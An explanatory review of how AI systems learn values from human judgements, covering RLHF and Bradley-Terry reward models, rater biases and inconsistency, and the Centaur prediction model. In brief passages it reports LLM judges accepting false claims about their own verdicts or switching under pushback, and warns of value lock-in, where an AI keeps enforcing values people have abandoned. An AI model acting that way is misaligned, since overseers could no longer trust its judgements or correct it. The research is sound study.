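# Learning human values from human judgements: what models pick up, what they distort, and whether they can go on without people

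## What does it mean to learn values from human judgements?

Learning values from human judgements means training a computer model on records of what people have preferred, scored, done or written, in the hope that the model's behaviour will fit what those people care about. Researchers took this approach because nobody knows how to write those values down as a rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. If an engineer tries to write a formula for success, the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. But most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, so the engineer can ask them to judge the robot's attempts and fit the formula to their judgements. Chatbot developers later used the same idea to shape their systems' answers.

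A judgement reflects more than the values of the person who made it. It also reflects how people think when they have little time or information. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick judgement from part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, give an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This mostly works, because the farther objects in any one scene do look more blurred. But people tend to overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear days. These errors are examples of a cognitive bias, a systematic, predictable departure of judgement from a stated standard of correctness or consistency (here, the measured distance). Averaging many guesses gets close to the truth if some are too long and others too short, but it doesn't remove an error the guesses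 share, such as the overestimate people make in haze.

Valuation is the process by which a person assigns worth to an option, as shown in a choice, a rating or a price. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, Brosch and Sander (2013) give the example of someone who must weigh taste against health to choose between a piece of chocolate and a salad. Biases can also affect valuation. In *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*, Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues (2022) describe how people may return to a poor fast-food restaurant because they remember it in more detail than the alternative. In one of their experiments, participants learned where snacks were on a screen and then chose between two hidden ones. When they could recall only one of the two, they often took it even if they liked it less than the average snack. Anyone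 who saw only the choices would overestimate how much participants liked the remembered snacks.

### The records

Models learn from several kinds of recorded judgement. In chatbot training, the most common is the comparison, in which a rater (a person who compares or scores model outputs to produce training data) sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A collection of these verdicts is called preference data. Ratings score a single answer, say from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. Demonstrations are answers people write for the model to imitate. Choices often come from ordinary use, as when an image generator offers four pictures and the user picks one. Ordinary text, which makes up most of a language model's training material, is also full of praise, complaint and advice, so the model learns from human judgements long before any rater is involved. Horter, Markham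 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that human biases come with these judgements.

Recording a human judgement loses some of the information in it. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a comparison only has to be better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. In early work at Anthropic, raters could mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the researchers used only which answer was better for training. Outsiders can rarely check such decisions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer had released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

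### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way of using these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model fitted to human preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an influential version from OpenAI. It started from GPT-3, a base model, which means a language model trained only to predict text. A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions.

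Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and had people write demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, they had raters rank different answers to the same request, for some 33,000 requests. Lambert gives an example of such a comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where the request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater marks the first as better. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to their rankings. A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer, so that it outputs one number for a whole answer instead of a prediction of the next word. The fitting adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get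 higher numbers than the ones they rejected.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No person judges these answers. Because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw, developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the outputs the language model gave at the start of this step, after its training on the demonstrations. The algorithm then maximises the average score minus λ times a measure of that movement, where the weight λ is called the drift penalty.

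Using a reward model saves human time. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where training can take thousands of hours of play. Their raters compared clips one or two seconds long, spent three to five seconds on each pair, and saw less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula and even harder to demonstrate.

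The method also worked with language. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of the trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

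### From comparisons to scores

To get from "this one is better" to a number, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater becomes more likely to pick the answer with the higher score. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in points between two players to give the chance that one beats the other.

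Suppose 75% of raters prefer A, and set β = 1. Then exp(−gap) = 1/0.75 − 1 = 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, about 1.10. If 90% preferred A, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.20. For a given β, the comparisons determine only the gap, so scores of 6.10 and 5 fit exactly as well as 1.10 and 0. The comparisons don't determine β either, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. With β = 2, the same 75% gives a gap of 0.55. Developers typically hold β constant and fit the scores to the comparisons.

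Fitting a reward model means doing this for thousands of pairs at once to find the scores that make the raters' verdicts most probable. The loss for each verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If A's score is currently 1.10 higher than B's, the loss is 0.29 when the rater picks A and 1.39 when the rater picks B. When the rater picks B, training pulls the two scores closer together.

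Nobody derived this formula from the psychology of people reading chatbot answers. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) wrote that it was still unclear why a method for matching players in games should suit pairs of texts.

How the formula accounts for mistakes matters most for learning values. It treats every choice of the lower-scored answer as random noise. For any β above zero, the higher-scored answer still gets more than half the votes on average. So if most raters pick an answer, the best fit gives that answer the higher score, whatever made them pick it.

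Horter and colleagues use a puzzle to show why this is a problem. People read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken, and was deeply concerned with discrimination as a philosophy student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model that fits those choices scores the wrong answer above the correct one, and adding more raters of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

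Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the difference is glaring. This changes the arithmetic a little (75% now implies a gap of ln 3.5, about 1.25) but doesn't fix the Linda case, since random slips favour neither answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many of people's departures from the best choice push in a consistent direction, such as those caused by how a question is framed, and that it is wrong to describe these as noise. Noise also describes disagreement poorly. If three quarters of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, the formula gives the same scores as it would if every rater wavered and chose A three quarters of the time.

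### Four different achievements

Someone who reports that a model has learned human values could mean any of four achievements. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The most modest sense of learning values is learning to predict judgements, such as which of two answers people will prefer. Researchers train reward models on this task and can measure success by holding back some verdicts and checking the predictions against them. In a related check, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had supplied no training data preferred their new model's answers about as often as the original raters did.

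Recovering the values behind people's judgements requires more than predicting the judgements. In the hazy-day example, a model with enough examples of people's guesses could predict them perfectly, including the errors haze causes, and still contain no estimate of the real distance. To recover the distance from the guesses, it would have to account for the way haze misleads people. We can check a distance with a tape measure, but we have no comparable way to measure how much a person values honesty over comfort, and behaviour alone may not reveal it. Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences which a bias can hide. This assumption seems reasonable for the Linda problem, where logic gives the answer, but much bolder for questions of taste or morals.

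A model that learns values from human judgements also has to handle new cases. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an example from American law, which traditionally gave a landowner everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A model that had accurately learned the old rule would have let any landowner stop a transcontinental flight from passing overhead. To reach the same decision as Congress and the Court, it would have needed to learn something about why landowners cared about the air above them and how little a plane at altitude took from them.

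A model might extend people's values well while they check its extensions, but go astray once they stop. Sotala also warns of "value lock-in", where an AI learns one set of values and keeps enforcing it after people have changed their minds. Even so, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and noticed a turn towards what they call "alignment without humans", in which models or simulated people supply the judgements because real raters are expensive, slow or supposedly unreliable.

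### What counts as a value?

Of those 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures.

The sample consists of papers that cite at least one of four influential works, including Christiano's and Ouyang's, so a tilt towards preferences is unsurprising. Two readers of the same paper also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether it defined values. Even so, the vagueness is real, and it covers at least three competing ideas of value.

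The first view is that a person's values are whatever their choices reveal. This view comes from economics, and it is appealing because it doesn't require knowing what goes on in the chooser's head. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives it mathematical backing. If someone's preferences meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then they choose as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, objects that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences shift with context and wording.

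Stated preference is what people say they prefer when someone asks. Strictly speaking, this is what RLHF collects, since raters do not have to live with the answers they pick. It can capture things that choices hide, such as a smoker's wish to quit. But a verdict on two paragraphs is a long way from what most people mean by their values. Psychologists use the word for stable principles that guide a person across situations, such as security or benevolence, and Brosch and Sander call these core values to keep them apart from the worth someone assigns to a chocolate bar. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* takes a sensible middle position:

 
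in this 2026 paper, preference judgements count as evidence about values without being interchangeable with them.

A considered judgement is one a person would hold after thinking it over. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes, describes the usual version as choices that people would defend if someone explained those choices back to them. This definition excludes the common wrong answer to the Linda problem, which most people would presumably withdraw once they saw the logic.

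Sotala criticises the utility function, and so mainly the use of revealed choice. The main objection is that a utility function treats a preference as a black box, with a situation going in and a decision coming out. Sotala thinks this is far more serious than the familiar complaint that people choose inconsistently. The black box hides inner conflict, such as that of a drug addict who may want the drug and also want not to want it. In one test, children get the treats from whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray although they understand the rule, which, read as revealed choice, would mean that they prefer fewer treats. The black box also ignores the difference between wanting and liking, which depend on distinct processes in the brain, so a compulsion counts for as much as a pleasure. It doesn't explain how values change. And because it leaves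 out reasons, it provides no way to work out how the old law of landownership should apply to aeroplanes.

An economist could answer some of this by defining utility over richer outcomes, so that being free of a craving counts as a good in itself. This is mathematically possible, but an addict behaves the same way whether we call the behaviour a taste for the drug or a failure to resist it. We could therefore no longer infer utilities from choices, which was the appeal of the original definition.

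Sotala proposes that values are concepts which people have come to associate with reward, and which therefore feel good or bad depending on context. This at least gives a model something with internal structure to learn. Sotala admits that the proposal is a sketch. It makes no new testable predictions yet, does not fully explain why people act against their own higher wishes, and puts liking ahead of wanting largely on intuition.

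The same paper raises a difficulty for considered judgement. When people think through a dilemma, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken. If those intuitions also bear on another dilemma, the order in which a person considers the two can determine what they conclude. The question of what a person would think on reflection may then have several correct answers, depending on which dilemma they consider first.

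## Do people's recorded judgements show what they value?

A judgement shows what someone values only if it depends much more on the options than on how or when the person was asked. For about sixty years, psychologists have tested whether judgements meet this condition, using gambles, opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. Since 2024, several groups have run similar tests on the kinds of comparison used to train AI.

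### Opposite valuations from the same person

Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed pairs like this to 173 students and asked which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many who had chosen a safe bet now set a higher price on the risky one, a pattern called preference reversal. 127 of the 173 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. A reward model fitted to these students' choices would score the safe bet higher, while one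 fitted to their prices would score the risky bet higher.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether each student could have had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it. No error rates fitted the data, and the nearest fit made reversals equally common in both directions. Students actually chose the safe bet and priced the risky one higher in 42% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3%. They had felt as sure of the choices they later contradicted as of their other choices.

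In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and saw every bet three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency to these eleven and, if that didn't persuade them, explained how he could exploit it. He would sell a student the risky bet at the student's own price, swap it for the safe bet the student liked better, buy that back for less, and start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this scheme. Two refused to change, insisting that their original answers reflected how they really felt.

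This probably happens because the two questions direct attention to different things. Someone naming a price in dollars starts from the dollar amount they could win, here $16, and adjusts it downwards by too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the odds. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports a test of this idea in which reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the cash was replaced with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. Reversals also occur without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

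Economists had good reason to hope that preference reversals would go away, since their theories assume that people have one ranking however you ask for it. Slovic describes how David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with controls for thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also reports them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Later experimenters eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Chatbot raters rarely score the same output twice, so they have little chance to discover that they contradict themselves.

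### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

Slovic concludes that people often form a preference while answering a question instead of recalling one they already had. These "constructed preferences" are shaped by how the question is put. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours the view that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them.

Wording can affect people's answers as much as the type of question does. Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are the same. This effect, called framing, and preference reversals both undermine the utility functions described in the previous section, because no single set of scores can reproduce rankings that change with the wording or the method. We also can't just declare one method correct. Psychologists say that people "overprice"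 the risky bet, but Slovic warns that this label doesn't make their choice between the bets their true preference.

A constructed preference still reflects something about the person. Both the odds and the prize are sensible things to care about, and the question affects how much weight the person gives each one. A non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter, reflects less about the person.

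In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes, survey answers with no real opinion behind them. He used surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse inferred that some people had fixed opinions and most of the others answered more or less at random. This explanation fitted almost perfectly for the role of government and private business in housing and electric power, on which fewer than a fifth of voters seemed to have a real opinion. The questions themselves probably didn't cause the inconsistency, because people who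 had brought up a topic unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research suggesting that people answer questions they have no view on because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, but a rater who has to pick one of two answers doesn't have that option.

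### Asking the same moral question again

One might expect moral judgements to be steadier than opinions on housing policy. We wouldn't mind if a friend ordered pasta one day and pizza the next, but we would want an explanation if they condemned the death penalty on Monday and defended it on Tuesday.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and repeated them about a week later. On average, 14% of the answers moved from the "should do it" side of the scale to the "should not" side, or the reverse. Reconsideration, which would be no cause for concern, seems to explain only a small share of these changes. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of them. A reasoned change should also last, yet people who had switched once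 were more likely to switch again in a third round. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that some of the instability may come from the survey, since people may not take an imaginary runaway trolley as seriously as a real one.

Kidney allocation is closer to a decision that an AI system might help with. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, and 12% to 14% of the time in the controversial cases. In one controversial case, one patient would gain ten years of life, had waited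 longer and supported an elderly relative, while the other would gain twenty years. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six cases.

On controversial cases, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the instability. Their answers were least stable when the patients came out nearly equal after each detail was weighted by how much it seemed to matter to that person. This partly supports the Bradley-Terry model, which also predicts that people will waver most when two scores are close. If all instability were of this kind, it would be reasonable to call it noise.

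But people also seem to change how they decide. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more heavily on the one or two facts about a patient that mattered most to them. These participants may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and their choices would look the same in both cases. An AI system should learn from their earlier answers if they were tired, but from their later ones if they were working out their views.

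Models trained on one person's choices were also less accurate for unstable participants. Their error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those who were stable in both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a model that gives one answer per case can't match two contradictory ones. But for the unstable group, error also tended to grow with the number of questions since training, which suggests that some of their views were shifting over time. The study covered days and used hypothetical patients, so it doesn't show how much people's views drift over years.

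### Inconsistent raters in AI data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problems in data on AI systems. They sorted raters' answers into four types and suggested a different treatment for each. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Each pair or set of scores comes from one person rating the same exchange.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
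|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A confusing task or a careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
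| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political claim scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A researcher can ask the same question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about other items that involve the same value. Low consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. The tests would miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", because that rater's answers would be consistent.

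In PRISM, 20% of the pairs of scores that one person gave to very similar items differed by 15 points or more. The same was true of 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 contradictory cases from PRISM in which the exchange was identical. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine preference. These counts cover only the contradictions, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on what the exchange was about. Ghafouri and colleagues count wildly different scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people nothing to have a view about, so it is unsurprising that every contradiction over generic content ended up in that category.

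The rewording test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged equivalent. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Both would be dangerous, but the first includes an open request to ignore alarms, while the second sounds more like engineering. I suspect some raters were judging the requester's apparent intent, which is reasonable to consider when scoring harm.

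Inconsistent raters also affect the combined scores, which matter more for training. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient, so adding more of them would not average out the effect.

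This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Strict raters may look consistent partly because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. A developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographics, ideology and psychological measures explained little or none of the inconsistency.

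### Could strain push many raters the same way?

Inconsistency that skews judgements in one direction is especially worrying if many raters share the cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters working under prolonged stress may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper sets out this hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for auditing publicly available models, but it contains no data on raters.

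Even a small shift in raters' judgements could matter. Suppose that raters under strain make a fifth of all comparisons, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. Support for that answer then rises by three points across the dataset, say from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, this adds about 0.12 to the gap between the scores. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the trained model giving the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the drift penalty. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

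Evidence of such strain comes mainly from content moderators, who spend their days looking at violent and abusive material. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that raters' liking for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed to test it. Outsiders could check whether a model is unusually comforting when users are in distress, but this wouldn't show that raters' strain was the cause, because the company may have intended it. The idea is plausible and worth testing, but still speculative.

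### Swapped choices and swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if they were shown an option they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Psychologists first demonstrated the failure to notice such a switch, called choice blindness, with photographs of faces. Wu had 50 online participants compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected.

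Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or ignored the other 91%. Some defended in detail the answer they had not chosen. One had chosen an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed a muddled answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure overstates how oblivious people were. In about a third of swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally picked, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and another 36% were too vague to tell. Some people may have noticed the swap and not mentioned it. The swap also happened after the choice, so an ordinary training dataset would still have recorded what the person picked. The experiment shows that people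 hold these preferences weakly, but not that the recorded preferences are wrong. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is more direct evidence about the recorded judgements.

In a second experiment, Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen model judges, which are language models asked to compare outputs. After each judge picked an answer, Wu congratulated it on having picked the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In this version, the judges could reread the reasons they had given. When Wu had them give only a verdict at first, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, and for DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 52%. Six judges rejected the claim almost every time in both versions.

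Open disagreement was much more effective than calm misinformation at getting judges to switch their choices. When Wu correctly stated a judge's choice but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, the median judge switched 91% of the time. Thirteen judges took part in a clean version of this test. Judges in a training pipeline would not normally face this kind of pushback, and the models were all older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026. Still, replacing people with models doesn't guarantee stable preferences.

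In the third experiment, Wu took a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic and switched the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on a random share of them. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on the results and measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved with 16% of labels switched for the smaller model and with 33% for the larger one. Accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred, the usual measure of quality, fell much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels switched and by 4.5 points with 30%.

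The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this effect. In the earlier example, 90% of raters prefer answer A, which gives a score gap of about 2.20. Switching 19% of the labels at random lowers apparent support for A to about 75%, which halves the gap to 1.10. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and that is still A. So a halved gap does not by itself mean that the reward model has learned half as much about what people prefer.

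Switching 30% of the labels also did damage, making the smaller model rank about a fifth of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. The damage was far greater when Wu concentrated the switches on close calls. Switching the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings, almost as many as switching half of all labels at random, while switching the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%. This matters because people's judgements in the kidney studies were also least stable on close calls.

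Finally, Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and had a reward model trained on the original labels grade the picks. With half the labels switched, the picks were no better than random ones, because such labels contain no information about which answer people preferred. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it got more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

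### What a comparison can still show

Preference data is still useful, because many comparisons have a clearly better answer, as with the two explanations of why the sky is blue in the previous section. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences in such cases, and the 99% consistency on easy kidney cases supports this. They are concerned about judgements of political neutrality, harm or emotional support, which developers increasingly ask raters to make.

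Even an unstable preference can be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues regard picking A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, and think that training on it can be defensible. The person may be weighing several legitimate considerations that usually favour A. I find this convincing as long as the data covers a reasonable range of contexts. If A is shown first in half the comparisons and B in the other half, order effects average out. But if every rater reads the same instructions, any effect of the instructions' wording is present in every comparison, and the dataset may capture only the 25% of contexts in which the person would have picked B.

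A 75% preference for A can also include choices from raters who have no opinion. Suppose that half of the raters firmly prefer A and the other half toss a coin. A then gets 75% of the choices, with 50% coming from the first group and 25% from the second. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same scores here as it does for the divided raters in the previous section, although everyone with an opinion here prefers A. A more elaborate statistical model could estimate each rater's reliability separately, but it would need enough answers from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions could help to identify the coin-tossers.

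## Can a model predict human judgements in situations it has not seen?

Researchers test how well a model predicts people's judgements, sound or unsound, on records they held back from its training. The difficulty of the test depends on how those records differ from the training data. They might come from a new person doing a familiar task, a familiar task told as a different story, or a kind of task that is not in the training data.

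### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They took Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a narrower dataset called Psych-101. This dataset contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win. In others, they pick between gambles, remember letters, or say which of three objects is the odd one out. Centaur learned to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the session.

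Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it with the same negative-logarithm loss used for reward models. Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists build for individual tasks. Since exp(−0.44) is 0.64, Centaur typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

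Three harder tests changed the task as well as the people. The table converts all the losses to typical probabilities in the same way.

| What was new | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Task structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
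| Domain (logic questions from a law school test) | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur came out ahead each time, but the size of its lead should be interpreted with care. Random guessing among three slot machines is right 33% of the time, so the specialised model was barely better than chance. Binz and colleagues had set its parameters on a two-machine task, and it transferred badly to three. On the logic questions, Centaur improved on Llama, but its predictions of people's answers were still far from certain. Binz and colleagues also tested six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur clearly beat Llama on five, and the difference on the sixth could have been due to chance.

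Another test checked whether Centaur shares a human limitation. In the original study, people predicted the moves of players in four economic games, and found artificial agents harder to predict than human players with matching statistics. Centaur, put in the participants' place, predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with only 35%. The lower accuracy on artificial players is evidence that Centaur shares the limitation, because a program that simply picked up any regularity should have predicted both well. The 64% applies only to this test, though press reports have sometimes given it as Centaur's accuracy across all its experiments. The same figure appears in the table by coincidence.

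### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. A model could therefore predict many choices from people's habits, without information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. On some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even after Xie and Zhu removed all information about the task. On others, it did worse than those models once they removed the earlier choices.

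A result from Centaur's developers supports the same conclusion. They estimated a noise ceiling for one set of gambles and one set of choices between earlier and later payments. This ceiling is the best score anyone could expect, given that people don't always answer the same question the same way. Centaur exceeded it when given a participant's earlier choices, which contain information that the usual estimate leaves out. When Centaur predicted each choice separately, it reached only about half the ceiling, level with the specialised models.

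A model can fairly use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, since someone who has turned down nine risky gambles has shown something about their attitude to risk. But a reward model is usually given one request and two answers, with no record of the rater's earlier choices. Centaur's weaker result is therefore the closer comparison for chatbot training.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or deleted everything except the keys participants had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks after each of the first two changes, and on two of the four when it saw only the keys. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical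 cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds. Centaur had to predict what participants did, and the rest of the transcript still showed them pressing other keys. A person asked to guess the next key would reasonably conclude that participants were not following the instruction. The transcript also still described each trial, for example how leafy a tree was and how many points it earned, so a reader could work out much of the task without the original instructions. Centaur also predicted better with the original text in every comparison, so it was making some use of what Liu and Ding removed.

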